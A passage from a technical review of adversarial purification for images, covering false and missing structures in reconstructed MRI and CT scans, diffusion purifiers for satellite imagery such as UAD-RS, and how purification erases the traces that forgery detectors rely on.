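
The test set had 245 abnormal images and only 25 normal ones. A model that calls every image abnormal gets all 25 normal ones wrong but still has an F1 score of 490/515, or 95.1%. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o all got this result, with a specificity (the share of normal images that a model labels correctly) of 0%. MedGemma 4B labeled one normal image correctly.

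The table adds a hypothetical model that can tell the two groups apart. Balanced accuracy averages the share of abnormal images found and the share of normal images cleared, so guessing gives 50%.

| Model | Abnormal images found (of 245) | Normal images cleared (of 25) | F1 | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o | 245 | 0 | 95.1% | 50.0% |
| MedGemma 4B | 242 | 1 | 94.7% | 51.4% |
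| Invented useful model | 220 | 23 | 94.2% | 90.9% |

The useful model has the lowest F1 score. If a defense replaced every X-ray with a grey rectangle, a model that always answers "abnormal" would still score 95.1%. A stable F1 score on this test set therefore can't show that the findings are still visible in the images.

The same habit makes the comparison of two readings less reliable. A model that answers "abnormal" whatever the image shows will give the same answer both times, even if painting over the text has erased the diseased tooth from the image.

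The security results are less affected. When added text makes such a model switch to "normal", the attack has clearly had an effect, and a return to "abnormal" after the defense suggests that the text no longer influences the answer. This doesn't show that the model can detect the disease. To test that, the developers would need many more normal X-rays and questions with specific answers, such as which tooth is diseased and whether the problem is decay or an infection at the root.

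## False and missing structures in reconstructed MRI and CT

Software that reconstructs or denoises MRI and CT scans is meant to shorten scans or reduce the radiation dose, not to stop attacks. Studies of it are still useful evidence about purifiers, because much of this software relies on the same kind of learned prior and researchers have compared its output with patients' anatomy, which they have rarely done for purifiers.

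An MRI scanner doesn't record pixels directly. It measures the waves that make up the image, one line of frequencies at a time, and skipping lines makes the scan faster. At an acceleration factor of 4, the scanner records a quarter of the lines. Many different images would fit those measurements, so the software needs some other way to choose between them. Heckel, Jacob and colleagues (2024), in *Deep learning for accelerated and robust MRI reconstruction*, write the usual approach as

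$$\min_x\; \|Ax - y\|^2 + \lambda R(x)$$

Here $y$ stands for the measurements, and $A$ converts an image $x$ into the measurements the scanner would have recorded for it. The first term, called data consistency, penalizes images that disagree with the actual measurements. The second term, $R$, is the prior and penalizes implausible images, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms. Older software used simple priors designed by hand, and newer software learns them from earlier scans.

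In low-dose CT, the scanner takes all its measurements but with less radiation, so the image is noisier and the software has to separate noise from anatomy.

### The 2020 fastMRI challenge

*Results of the 2020 fastMRI Challenge for Machine Learning MR Image Reconstruction* (Muckley, Riemenschneider and colleagues, 2020) describes a competition that produced some of the clearest examples of invented anatomy. The organizers collected 7,299 complete brain scans and set aside 894 for evaluation. They deleted most of the lines of raw data from these scans, asked teams to reconstruct the images and compared the results with the complete versions. Two tracks used acceleration factors of 4 and 8. A third, also at factor 4, used scans from manufacturers whose scanners were not in the training data.

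Eight groups submitted 19 entries. The organizers chose three finalists per track by structural similarity (SSIM). Six radiologists then ranked the finalists on six cases per track by how well the images showed the disease, using the complete scans as a reference. They didn't know which team had produced which image.

At factor 4, the finalists reproduced most images well, and some radiologists saw no major differences between the finalists. But two finalists added a few false blood vessels near a distortion in the magnetic field. At factor 8, one added a bright line that looked like a fluid-filled cleft and blurred the edge of a tumor. In the third track, an entry added a false vessel or sulcus (a groove in the brain's surface).

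Some models also made abnormalities look like a normal sulcus or vessel. Several radiologists found none of the images at factor 8 or in the third track acceptable.

The published examples show that leading systems in the challenge made such errors. They come from three of the five teams that reached a final, but Muckley and colleagues don't report how often the errors occurred. Such rates are generally hard to obtain because, according to *HalluGen* (2025), labeling hallucinations takes experts, who often disagree.

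### Why SSIM missed the false vessels

The images with false structures had high SSIM scores. SSIM averages the similarity of two images over small windows, so an error that covers few windows hardly affects the score. Suppose a false vessel is 3 pixels wide and 30 long in an image of 320 by 320 pixels. It affects about 0.3% of the windows if each is 7 by 7 pixels. If similarity in those windows falls from 0.96 to 0.3, the score for the whole image falls by only 0.002. Averaged over a scan of 16 slices, the loss is about 0.0001.

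Harmless changes can lower SSIM far more than false structures do. One team made the empty background around the head almost pure black, while the reference images had faint noise there. This made no difference to diagnosis but lowered the team's SSIM by about 0.3, roughly 150 times as much as the false vessel in the example.

All five finalist teams had also trained their models to maximize SSIM or a close variant of it. This training does little to prevent false vessels, and scoring the results with SSIM can't reveal them.

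The finalist with the highest SSIM was also the radiologists' top choice in 16 of the 18 cases. SSIM can help to rank methods when the differences are large, but a high score doesn't establish that a particular image is faithful. Developers still rely heavily on such scores. *Evaluating the Safety of Deep Learning-Based Brain MRI Reconstruction* (2026) reviews 263 studies and finds that only 21.7% included any assessment by human readers. None reported how closely rankings based on pixel-based scores matched the readers' rankings.

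Comparing images patch by patch can reveal a false vessel that an average over the whole image could hide. *sFRC for assessing hallucinations in medical image restoration* (2026) presents a program that checks how well each patch of the output agrees with a reference at each level of detail. But the program needs a trustworthy reference image, which a hospital doesn't have after a shortened scan.

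### Tumors that depend on the training set

A model that learns to imitate a set of images can also learn how common disease is in that set. Cohen, Luck and Honari (2018) showed this in *Distribution Matching Losses Can Hallucinate Features in Medical Image Translation*. They trained models to convert one type of brain MRI (FLAIR) into another (T1), which shows the same tissue with different contrast. One model, a CycleGAN, learned to make its outputs as a group resemble a set of target images. It removed tumors when the target set contained only healthy brains, and added tumors to healthy brains when the target set contained only brains with tumors.

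In one study, researchers varied the share of tumor images in the target set from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points and trained three kinds of model on each mix, for 33 models in total. They then ran an automatic classifier on 300 converted images to detect tumors. It found tumors more often in the CycleGAN's output as the share of tumor images in the target set rose. The classifier was only 80% accurate, so the exact shares are uncertain, but the upward trend was clear.

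A CycleGAN also learns to convert each image back to the original type, but this doesn't guarantee that the converted image preserves the visible content. The model can encode the information it needs for the reverse conversion in a form people can't see. A tumor can therefore be invisible in the converted image and reappear when the model converts it back.

The most consistent of the three models was trained only to minimize the pixel-by-pixel difference from the correct image. It still couldn't convert tumors properly when its training data contained none. The comparison wasn't entirely fair because this model, unlike the CycleGAN, learned from matching pairs of images.

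Cohen and colleagues call their example a caricature, and no sensible developer would deliberately train a diagnostic tool only on healthy brains. But an ordinary training set may well contain no examples of a rare disease, which makes that disease's share 0%. Cohen and colleagues also show images that the classifier labeled correctly after all 33 conversions, although the tumor faded in some and grew in others. A test that checks only whether a tumor is present would miss these changes, which matter because doctors use a tumor's size to plan treatment and judge whether it is working.

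### Separating the prior's errors from other errors

A false structure doesn't always come from the prior, since noise or an inaccurate model of the scanner can also cause one. Bhadra, Kelkar and colleagues (2021), in *On Hallucinations in Tomographic Image Reconstruction*, separate these causes by splitting each image into two parts:

$$x = x_{\text{meas}} + x_{\text{null}}$$

The measurements determine $x_{\text{meas}}$ reliably. They contain no usable information about $x_{\text{null}}$, so the prior has to supply it.

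Suppose a scan has only two pixels, with true values 7 and 3, and the scanner measures only their sum, 10. Without a prior, the natural estimate is (5, 5), which is the measured part of the true image. The missing part is the remainder, (2, −2). If the software outputs 4 and 6, the sum is right but the missing part is (−1, 1), so the prior has made the wrong pixel brighter. An output of 8 and 4 has the right difference between the pixels, but its sum is 12, which contradicts the measurement.

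Bhadra and colleagues draw a separate "hallucination map" for each part. The map of the measured part compares the output with what the measurements imply, so anyone with the scanner's data can compute it. The map of the missing part requires the true image, so it can be computed only in experiments. It also leaves out places where the software adds nothing to the missing part, so detecting erased detail requires a separate check. For example, an output of 5 and 5 would count as free of hallucination even though the difference between the two pixels has disappeared.

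The maps were tested on simulated MRI scans at an acceleration factor of 3. A neural network trained on adult brains did better on new adult scans than two methods that don't learn from other scans. On scans of children with epilepsy, from different scanners, it lost that advantage and produced false structures. Some of these appeared in an ordinary map of all errors but not in the map of the missing part, so they probably came from noise or from errors in the scanner model.

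To find the important errors, Bhadra and colleagues kept only the strongest 5% of the map and discarded regions smaller than 100 pixels. That is reasonable for a demonstration, but it would probably miss an erased lesion of nine pixels.

Learned software can also leave out details that the scanner did record. *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems* (2026) describes tests in which researchers inserted small details into brain scans. A neural network treated their faint traces in the measurements as noise and produced almost the same image as it did without the details. Checking the output against the measurements can reveal such an omission only if the detail left a distinguishable trace in them.

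### The cost of a realistic image

Making a restored image look more realistic can make it less reliable. Cohen, Kligvasser and colleagues (2024), in *Looks Too Good To Be True*, prove a limit on how far software can avoid this. (The first author is not the Cohen of the tumor experiment.)

In a simple case from their paper, a pixel's true value follows a bell curve with a variance of 1, and the software receives that value with added noise, also of variance 1. The software's best estimate is the average of the plausible true values, and its error has a variance of 0.5. But these estimates vary less than real pixels do, which makes restored images look unnaturally smooth. To look fully real, the output has to vary as much as the true values, so the software in effect picks one of the plausible values at random. The error then combines the uncertainty about the true value with the randomness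 of the pick, so its variance rises to 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.

The general result has the same form:

$$U(P) \;\ge\; \eta(P)\,U_{\text{inherent}}, \qquad 1 \le \eta(P) \le 2$$

$P$ is the permitted departure from realism, and $U(P)$ is the lowest uncertainty any software can achieve for that $P$. $U_{\text{inherent}}$ is the uncertainty that remains because the input doesn't fully determine the true image. At perfect realism, $P$ is zero and $\eta$ is 2, so the uncertainty is at least twice $U_{\text{inherent}}$.

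This assumes that the input has lost information, because $U_{\text{inherent}}$ is zero if software can recover the image exactly. It also assumes that the output depends only on that input. "Perfect realism" means that, for each input, the outputs have exactly the same distribution as the true images that could have produced it, which is stricter than looking convincing to a person. The exact shape of $\eta$ depends on the mathematical measure of realism.

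Uncertainty here means entropy power, a measure of how widely the errors spread, which equals the variance for a single bell curve. Doubling it doesn't mean twice as many false lesions, since much of the extra error could be in harmless texture. Cohen and colleagues experimented on everyday photographs, enlarging small images or filling in missing areas. Methods that produced more realistic images generally had higher uncertainty, but the tests didn't measure how often the errors would affect a diagnosis.

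### Small lesions in denoised scans

Commercial tools have performed better in recent clinical tests than the challenge might suggest. For *Deep learning reconstruction for detection of liver lesions* (2025), Njølstad, Jensen and colleagues scanned each of 44 patients at three radiation doses during a single injection of contrast agent. They processed every scan twice, once with an older noise-reduction method and once with a commercial deep-learning method at its strongest setting. Two radiologists looked for lesions without knowing the dose or method. The table gives the share of the 233 lesions of 10 mm or less that at least one radiologist found.

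| Average dose | Older method | Deep learning |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 79.4% | 79.0% |
| 54% of standard | 55.8% | 54.9% |
| 36% of standard | 43.8% | 45.1% |

At the same dose, the methods performed about equally well, although deep learning reduced the measured noise by 40%. False alarms were also similar, with 25 for the older method and 21 for deep learning at the standard dose. The deep-learning method did no clear harm, but it didn't recover the lesions that the lower dose had hidden, so a clean-looking low-dose scan could give a doctor false confidence.

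The results for the smallest lesions are less reassuring. Of the 64 that measured 5 mm or less, the radiologists found slightly fewer with deep learning than with the other method at every dose: 42 versus 43, 29 versus 32, and 16 versus 21. The numbers are too small to tell whether the differences are due to chance. Both methods reduce noise, so the study doesn't compare denoised images with untouched ones.

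In brain MRI, denoising has helped radiologists find small tumors. *Deep learning-based image enhancement for improved black blood imaging in brain metastasis* (Oh, Paik and colleagues, 2025) tested software from AIRS Medical, the company that won all three tracks of the fastMRI challenge. The main analysis covered 193 patients, half of whom had metastases. With the software, radiologists found 86% of metastases, up from 79%, and 78% of those under 5 mm, up from 69%.

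The average number of false alarms per patient rose from 0.09 to 0.12, which could be chance. One reader's false alarms rose from 25 to 38, while the other's fell from 8 to 7. In one case, the software had made a real blood vessel more conspicuous, so that it looked like a tumor. A test that checks only for invented structures would not count this error of interpretation.

*Super-resolution deep learning reconstruction improves brain MRI quality and detection of metastases* (Asari, Yasaka and colleagues, 2025) compares two deep-learning methods on 47 patients and also reports better detection.

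Evidence on diffusion models is thinner. In *Diffusion Probabilistic Generative Models for Accelerated, in-NICU Permanent Magnet Neonatal MRI* (2025), a study of newborns, readers checked for false and missing structures. The model rarely removed real structures but added slight false ones in a small percentage of cases. The researchers didn't compare diagnoses.

*Accelerating Stroke MRI With Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2026) reports two neuroradiologists' scores for image quality and how clearly the images showed brain structures, but it doesn't report how many lesions they found. One reader scored reconstructions from half the data higher than the standard scans on several measures. These scores don't measure faithfulness, because a reconstruction can't be more faithful than the standard scan used as its reference.

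*One Step Is Optimal* (2026) used computed observers, programs that stand in for a human reader, to test three types of neural network that denoise low-dose CT scans. For the highest-contrast lesions, it reports lower detectability after denoising in all 27 runs, with no clear increase in false lesion-like signals. Detectability ($d'$) was about 6 before denoising, a level at which an observer who knows what to look for is almost never wrong, so a moderate loss might make no practical difference. The result still shows that a denoiser can remove evidence of a lesion without adding false structures.

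### A purifier starts from a complete image

The error rates in accelerated MRI don't apply to purifiers, because a purifier receives every pixel, while MRI software at acceleration factor 8 has to supply seven eighths of the lines. A complete image file has no missing part in Bhadra and colleagues' sense. Anyone who keeps the original can subtract it from the purified image and see every change, without knowing the patient's true anatomy. The subtraction doesn't show which changes removed an attack and which removed a finding, but a radiologist can examine the places where the images differ.

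The original also limits what the clean image could have been. If an attacker can change each pixel by at most two grey levels, any larger change by the purifier moves that pixel outside the range of possible clean values. DiffPure's typical error on unattacked photographs is about 14 levels. MRI software usually includes a data-consistency step to keep the reconstructed image consistent with the scanner's measurements, and AMRM-Pure similarly limits the correction at each pixel.

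The theorem on realism doesn't imply that a purifier must invent anything either. For a complete, unattacked image, there is no inherent uncertainty about what the file recorded, and leaving the file unchanged is perfectly realistic and perfectly faithful. A diffusion purifier creates uncertainty by adding noise and then reconstructing the image from the noisy version alone. The theorem then applies, so a perfectly realistic reconstruction has at least twice the uncertainty that the noise made unavoidable.

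The purifier adds considerable noise compared with the noise in a low-dose scan. Radiologists in the liver study viewed a range of 350 Hounsfield units, which measure CT brightness. If software spreads that range over 256 grey levels, the setting Ankile and colleagues used for lymph nodes ($t^*$ = 0.04) adds about 25 units of noise. The low-dose liver scans had about 15 units in total with the older method, and the radiologists missed more than half of the small lesions. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because a purifier's noise is independent from pixel to pixel and averages out more easily than CT noise.

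The improvement in finding brain metastases is weak evidence that a purifier would help. Like a purifier, that software worked on finished images, but it only reduced existing noise, whereas a diffusion purifier adds noise of its own.

Errors made by purifiers can escape notice in the same way. A purifier trained on too few examples of a disease can make diseased tissue look normal, and a high SSIM score, a radiologist's preference for the image or a correct label doesn't rule out such a change. A purifier also can't be relied on to correct false anatomy introduced at an earlier step. *Triggering hallucinations in model-based MRI reconstruction via adversarial perturbations* (2026) describes attacks on the reconstruction software. If such an attack adds a realistic sulcus, the purifier may keep it because it fits the purifier's prior for normal anatomy.

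## Purifying satellite images

Analysts use AI models to map land cover, count vehicles and assess damage in satellite images. As in medicine, the answer may depend on an object only a few pixels wide. *Universal Adversarial Defense in Remote Sensing Based on Pre-trained Denoising Diffusion Models* (Yu, Ghamisi and Xu, 2024) presents UAD-RS, a purifier for satellite and aerial images that works much like DiffPure.

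### One diffusion model against seven attacks

Many defenses need separate training for each attack and each classifier. Yu and colleagues instead trained one diffusion model per image collection and used it against every attack. They tested it on four collections:

- UCM has 2,100 aerial images in 21 land-use classes.
- AID has 10,000 images from Google Earth in 30 classes.
- Vaihingen has 33 large aerial images in which every pixel has one of six land-cover labels.
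- Zurich Summer has 20 satellite images with eight such labels.

On the first two, a classifier names the whole scene. On the other two, a segmentation model labels each pixel.

The attacks greatly reduced the accuracy of some undefended classifiers. On UCM, a ResNet-18 classified 96.4% of clean images correctly but only 0% to 36% of attacked ones, depending on the attack. On AID, a ResNet-18 also scored 96.4% on clean images, and with UAD-RS it scored between 34.5% and 69.3% on attacked ones.

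The two lowest AID scores came from Mixcut and Mixup, the only attacks computed on a substitute model instead of the classifier. These low scores are worrying because an outsider is more likely to be able to use such attacks.

The table shows the share of pixels that U-Net, a segmentation model, labeled correctly in the attacked Zurich images. On clean images, it labeled 75.3% correctly.

| Attack | No defense | UAD-RS |
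|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 65.6% | 71.8% |
| IFGSM | 43.3% | 66.2% |
| CW | 33.5% | 64.4% |
| Jitter | 65.0% | 71.9% |
| TPGD | 53.8% | 69.0% |
| Mixcut | 41.7% | 59.0% |
| Mixup | 42.6% | 59.2% |

Purification helped U-Net every time, but it made two other models worse. PSPNet's accuracy under Mixup fell from 54.9% to 53.1%, and FCN-8s's accuracy under Mixcut fell from 64.0% to 62.1%. Their F1 scores, averaged over the eight classes, fell by about five points each. That average gives every class equal weight, however few pixels it covers, so purification probably did most of its damage in the less common classes. Yu and colleagues don't report scores for each class, so the effect on cars is unknown even for Vaihingen, where cars are one of the six classes.

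The comparison with older purifiers is partly unreliable. The scores for one of them, TGDN, are identical for Vaihingen and Zurich, and one of the Zurich scores is five points higher than the same model's accuracy on clean images. At least one set of figures is probably a copying error.

Two other gaps make it hard to judge how well UAD-RS would work in everyday use. Yu and colleagues computed the attacks without the purifier, so an attacker who adapts to it might do better. They also don't report accuracy on clean images after purification.

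The UAD-RS paper acknowledges that its method is slower than purifiers that clean an image in one step, and that training the diffusion model takes a lot of computation. The method may also denoise unevenly when an image contains extremely bright pixels, as the Zurich images often do. A model trained on UCM protected AID images less well than one trained on AID, by 3 to 21 points, so an operator who adds a new satellite may need a new purifier.

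### Choosing the noise level from a set of images

UAD-RS chooses its purification strength automatically. It purifies 100 randomly chosen attacked images at twelve strengths, from 10 to 120 of the diffusion model's 1,000 steps. It then selects the strength whose output has the lowest Fréchet inception distance (FID) from clean images and uses it for the whole test set.

FID compares two sets of images through the features that a neural network computes from them. It usually relies on a general image-recognition network called Inception, but UAD-RS uses the classifier it is defending. The standard formula is

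$$\text{FID} = \|\mu_p-\mu_c\|^2 + \operatorname{tr}\!\left(\Sigma_p+\Sigma_c-2(\Sigma_p\Sigma_c)^{1/2}\right)$$

Here $\mu_p$ and $\mu_c$ are the average features of the purified and clean sets. The matrices $\Sigma_p$ and $\Sigma_c$ describe how the features vary and which ones vary together, and $\operatorname{tr}$ sums a matrix's diagonal. Leftover attack from too little noise and lost content from too much both shift the features away from their normal values, so FID should be lowest at an intermediate noise level.

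This is a sensible way to restore labels, but it can't protect individual objects, because FID doesn't compare each purified image with its original. Suppose one feature is the number of vehicles in an image, and image A has three while image B has four. If the purifier adds a vehicle to A and erases one from B, A now has four and B has three. The feature's average and spread are unchanged, so it adds nothing to the FID, although both images are now wrong.

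Erasing a single vehicle also barely changes the FID. In a set of 100 images, it lowers the average vehicle count by 0.01, which adds about 0.0001 to the FID. A slight color change that raises another feature by 0.2 in every image adds 0.04, or 400 times as much. Real features are less simple than a vehicle count, but the same averaging applies when a purifier fills in a crater or turns a damaged roof into an intact one.

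The method also needs attacked images in the sample it uses to choose a setting. In the experiments, all 100 images in the sample were attacked, but a random sample of an operator's incoming images might contain no attacks. The method would then probably choose the weakest setting, because that setting changes clean images least, and it might not stop a later attack. The operator could create attacked images for the sample, but the chosen strength would then depend on a guess about the attacker's method.

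### How many pixels a car covers

How easily a purifier erases a vehicle depends largely on the image's resolution, the width of ground each pixel covers. A car 4.5 meters long and 1.8 meters wide covers 8.1 square meters. At 0.3 meters per pixel, it is 15 pixels long and 6 wide, or 90 pixels. At 3 meters per pixel, it covers 0.9 of a pixel, and at 10 meters, 0.08 of a pixel.

The last two columns of the table give the AUC for detecting a car 100 grey levels brighter than the road and one 10 levels brighter. The values come from the earlier ideal-observer calculation, applied to a grey image after a purifier has added noise at $t^* = 0.1$, which is within UAD-RS's range. At 3 meters, the calculation assumes that the car lies within two pixels.

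| Ground per pixel | Pixels covered | AUC, bright car | AUC, dull car |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.09 m (Vaihingen) | 1,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.3 m (UCM) | 90 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| 0.62 m (Zurich Summer) | 21 | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| 3 m | 0.9 | 0.86 | 0.54 |
| 10 m | 0.08 | 0.55 | 0.51 |

At 10 meters per pixel, the purifier has little to erase, because the bright car makes only one pixel about 8 levels brighter and nobody could identify it as a car. The risk of erasing a vehicle is greatest at resolutions where it is visible but small or faint. Even when the AUC is high, the purifier's prior may replace the car with empty road.

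Some uses of satellite images depend on individual vehicles. *Scalable Dynamic Origin-Destination Demand Estimation Enhanced by High-Resolution Satellite Imagery Data* (2025) describes a program that detects cars and trucks at 0.3 meters per pixel to help estimate traffic. A purifier that erased one car in ten would bias that estimate, but a scene classifier would still recognize a parking lot with 36 cars instead of 40. Pixel accuracy would hardly change either. In a typical Zurich image of about a million pixels, a segmentation model that misses one car loses about 0.002 percentage points of accuracy.

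More recent satellite purifiers have the same gap in their tests, which measure scene classification and so don't require the model to find a particular vehicle. *Dual-Domain Adversarial Purification for Robust Remote Sensing Scene Classification* (2026) uses a diffusion purifier to suppress the fine detail in which the attack dominates, then randomly switches off parts of the classifier that attacks tend to exploit. The method improves robustness on UCM and AID, and its developers report a favorable balance between robustness and accuracy on clean images. Another defense, *Improving adversarial robustness in remote sensing scene classification via non-local feature decoupling*, also targets scene labels.

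### Lost and invented buildings in sharpened images

Direct evidence on individual objects comes mostly from super-resolution tools, which generate sharper images than the satellite recorded but aren't security purifiers. Many of them sharpen images from Sentinel-2, a European satellite mission with free data, from 10 meters per pixel to 2.5. This requires producing 16 pixels for each original one, and *DiffFuSR* (2025) notes that infinitely many sharp images could in theory have produced the same blurred one.

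*On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems* describes a way to test whether this ambiguity matters for a particular object. The researchers took a sharp image of buildings in good condition, pasted in damaged ones, and kept only the part of the change that disappears at 10 meters per pixel. The result still looked like a realistic picture of damaged buildings. Because both versions produce the same 10-meter image, no program could tell from that image alone which one was true. An intact roof in a sharpened image may therefore reflect the training images more than the actual roof.

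When the researchers tried to remove a group of houses in the same way, the houses only became blurred. Most of the evidence for them was visible at 10-meter resolution, so a program that keeps its output consistent with its input should preserve them. An analyst can therefore rely on a sharpened image to show whether houses are present, but not what condition they are in.

Some tools add structures that don't exist. *Can Location Embeddings Enhance Super-Resolution of Satellite Imagery?* (2025) criticizes a competing method for this. *InfScene-SR* (2026), which tests a different tool, reports no sign of added or deleted objects, which would appear as compact bright spots in a map of the errors. When a segmentation model was run on the sharpened images, its output overlapped the correct regions with a score of 0.755, almost the same as the 0.758 it reached on real high-resolution images.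 The error map is the stronger evidence, because a missing shed would hardly affect an overlap score.

Scores that measure invented detail can also mislead. *Beyond Pretty Pictures* (Retnanto et al., 2025) compared several tools for Sentinel-2 images. Simple enlargement, which adds no fine detail, had the lowest hallucination score. HighResNet had the lowest score among the learned tools, but its images were less useful for segmentation. A developer who chooses a purifier by such a score alone might pick one that blurs away small objects.

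Ryou, Ha and colleagues (2026), in *VHA*, propose a way to check whether processing has removed objects from an image or added them. Their program writes questions about the original image and about the processed one, then has a vision-language model answer both sets for both images. Questions about the original can reveal missing objects, and questions about the processed image can reveal added ones. They designed the method for general images, and it would work for satellite images only if the model can detect a vehicle 15 pixels long.

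### Taking another picture

A satellite operator can often check a doubtful object by photographing the place again, since many satellites pass over the same places regularly. An attacker would have to alter each new image as well. Doctors can repeat scans too, but that takes time and may expose the patient to more radiation.

Repeat images help less when the purifier tends to make the same mistake each time. Suppose it erases a certain crater in 30% of images. If the errors are independent, it erases the crater from all of three images only 2.7% of the time. If they all come from a prior that treats craters as noise, the figure could be as high as 30%. Invented objects are easier to rule out when they come from the purifier's random numbers, because a false truck is unlikely to appear twice in the same spot. But a real truck may have driven away between images, so repeat images are much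 better for checking craters and roofs than vehicles.

Combining several images before processing them can also reduce how much detail a network has to invent. In the comparison by Retnanto et al., HighResNet works from several images of the same place, while Swin2SR, which had the highest hallucination score, works from one. The two networks differ in other ways, so the number of images may not be the only reason Swin2SR scored higher.

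Other sensors provide a more independent check. Radar can detect a metal vehicle through clouds, and altering an ordinary photograph doesn't alter the radar image. Sentinel-2 records 13 bands of light, so if an attack changes only the visible bands, a model that reads the infrared ones may still give the right answer. But Yu and colleagues point out that researchers have also made adversarial examples for radar and multi-band images, so an attacker with access to all the files could alter them all.

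Purification can also cause errors in change detection, which compares images of the same place from different dates, because the purifier may alter each image differently. If it erases a building from the later image only, the program reports a demolition, and if it repairs a bombed roof in that image, the program misses the damage. The risk increases if UAD-RS picks a different noise level for each date, or if gating sends only one of the images to the purifier.

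Small purification errors can also create false signs of change. Suppose purification changes every pixel by a random amount with a standard deviation of 14 grey levels, about DiffPure's typical error on everyday photographs. The difference between two purified images of an unchanged place then has a standard deviation of about 20 levels. A program that flags any pixel that changes by more than 40 levels would flag about 4% of them, or roughly 43,000 in a million-pixel image. Using the same noise level and random numbers for both images would cancel some of these errors, but not those caused by changes in light or season. It is safer to compare the original images first and use the purified pair as a check, with an analyst examining any change that appears in only one comparison.

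## Purification that removes the traces of a forged photograph

Purification can destroy evidence that a photograph was forged. Examiners rely partly on faint patterns that come from the camera and the file format rather than the scene. A purifier can remove these patterns along with an attack, while leaving every object in place, including the forged one.

### The marks a camera leaves

Each step a digital camera takes to create an image leaves regular marks across the whole frame. The sensor adds noise with characteristic statistics. Most sensors also record only one color at each pixel, through a mosaic of red, green and blue filters, and the camera calculates the other two colors from neighboring pixels. A calculated value usually lies between its neighbors, so the highest and lowest values of each color tend to fall on the pixels that recorded it, in a pattern that repeats across the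 image. Finally, JPEG compression divides the image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, describes each block as a sum of waves and rounds many weak waves to zero.

Editing disturbs these marks. Suppose a forger copies a car from one JPEG photograph into another. The car keeps its original grid of blocks, which lines up with the surrounding grid only if the car has moved by a multiple of eight pixels both horizontally and vertically. A random placement has a 1 in 64 chance of lining up. A forgery detector called ZERO finds where the grid starts in each part of the image by counting the waves that JPEG has rounded to zero. Other detectors check for breaks in the color mosaic or the noise. TruFor, one of the strongest, combines a learned noise fingerprint with the image's visible content.

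### Forgery detectors before and after purification

In *Diffusion models meet image counter-forensics*, Tailanián, Gardella and colleagues (2023) applied diffusion purification to forged images from four public datasets and ran ten forgery detectors on the images before and after. They tested a plain version, which works like DiffPure, and a version that steers the reconstruction toward the input. They also tried BM3D, an ordinary denoiser with no generative model, which groups similar image patches and smooths them together.

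The table shows results for the FAU dataset and the five detectors that worked best on its original forgeries. The score is the area a detector marks correctly, divided by the total area it marks or should have marked, so a perfect score is 1.

| Detector | Traces it uses | Forged original | After plain diffusion | After BM3D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZERO | JPEG grid | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| TruFor | Noise and visible content | 0.34 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
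| Choi | Color mosaic | 0.27 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| CAT-Net | JPEG compression | 0.23 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Shin | Color mosaic | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.08 |

The figures for ZERO are uncertain because the paper's supplement gives different ones, 0.20 for the originals and 0.06 after BM3D. In both versions, ZERO scores almost nothing after diffusion. TruFor's remaining 0.05 also means little, because the correlation between the areas it marked and the areas actually forged fell from 0.40 to 0.04, where 0 is no better than guessing.

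BM3D removed the traces of forgery nearly as well as diffusion on this dataset, so non-generative tools can cause the problem too. An insurer that runs ordinary noise reduction on claimants' photographs could lose much of the same evidence.

TruFor's score fell less on two other datasets, from 0.26 to 0.11 on Korus and from 0.38 to 0.24 on COVERAGE. BM3D lowered it only to 0.20 and 0.29. The results for the fourth dataset, DSO-1, are best ignored. The areas TruFor marked as forged in the original forgeries had a correlation of −0.83 with the areas that were actually forged, which suggests that forged and genuine areas were swapped somewhere in the test.

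Many of the detectors were weak even before purification. On Korus, none of the others scored above 0.13 on the original forgeries. The study is good evidence that purification defeats detectors not adapted to it, but it doesn't show that purified forgeries are undetectable.

Diffusion changed a typical pixel in the FAU images by about six grey levels, compared with two for BM3D (converted from the paper's figures). But on a standard measure of how natural an image looks, where lower is better, the diffusion outputs scored 19.8, close to the 20.6 of the forged originals, while BM3D's scored 42.7. Diffusion replaces skin and other fine textures with plausible ones, while BM3D blurs them, which might make a viewer suspicious.

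### Why the two aims conflict

The noise a purifier adds helps to hide the traces of editing, just as it helps to hide a small nodule in a medical scan. The purifier then rebuilds the image using a prior learned from genuine photographs, in which the JPEG grid doesn't shift partway across an object such as a car. A security engineer wants the purifier to smooth away such faint irregularities because they could be an attack, but a forensic examiner needs them as evidence of editing.

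Steering the reconstruction toward the input preserved a little more of the evidence on Korus, where TruFor scored 0.16 instead of 0.11, but most of the loss remained. This is the same problem as with small lesions, and probably a harder one. With enough examples, a purifier could learn to preserve the shape of a lesion, but traces of editing can be almost any break in a fine pattern. A purifier that preserved all such breaks would also let many attacks through.

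A faithfulness check wouldn't reveal that purification had removed the traces of forgery, because every object in the purified photograph may match the file the claimant sent, including the pasted car. A radiologist can compare a purified scan with the original and look for a missing nodule, but the loss of a JPEG grid isn't visible to the eye.

### Newer forgery detectors

Later research confirmed the problem with newer tools. In *TGIF2*, Mareen, Karageorgiou and colleagues (2026) took photographs in which a generative model had replaced a region, enlarged them with a generative super-resolution tool and shrank them back to their original size. TruFor's F1 score for locating the edited pixels fell from 0.78 to about 0.2. Ordinary enlargement and shrinking lowered the scores of the three detectors tested by at most 0.14. The super-resolution tool regenerates fine detail from a prior, as security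 purifiers do, although it isn't one itself.

Some editing programs regenerate the entire photograph when a user changes one part of it. This removes the boundary between old and new pixels, and a detector called MMFusion scored only 0.13 on such images. Retraining it on regenerated images raised the score to 0.74, so purification may not erase everything a detector could use. But the gain depended on which generators produced the training images. When Mareen and colleagues retrained MMFusion on edits from one family of generators, it scored at least 0.76 on that family and at most 0.20 on the two others.

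*DiffusionPrint* (Giakoumoglou and Papadopoulos, 2026) looks for the generator's fingerprint in the edited region instead of the camera's marks. This improved the results of both TruFor and MMFusion, and also worked with generators that were not in the training data. It probably helps less if someone purifies the whole photograph afterwards, because the purifier would leave its own fingerprint on both the edited and unedited parts.

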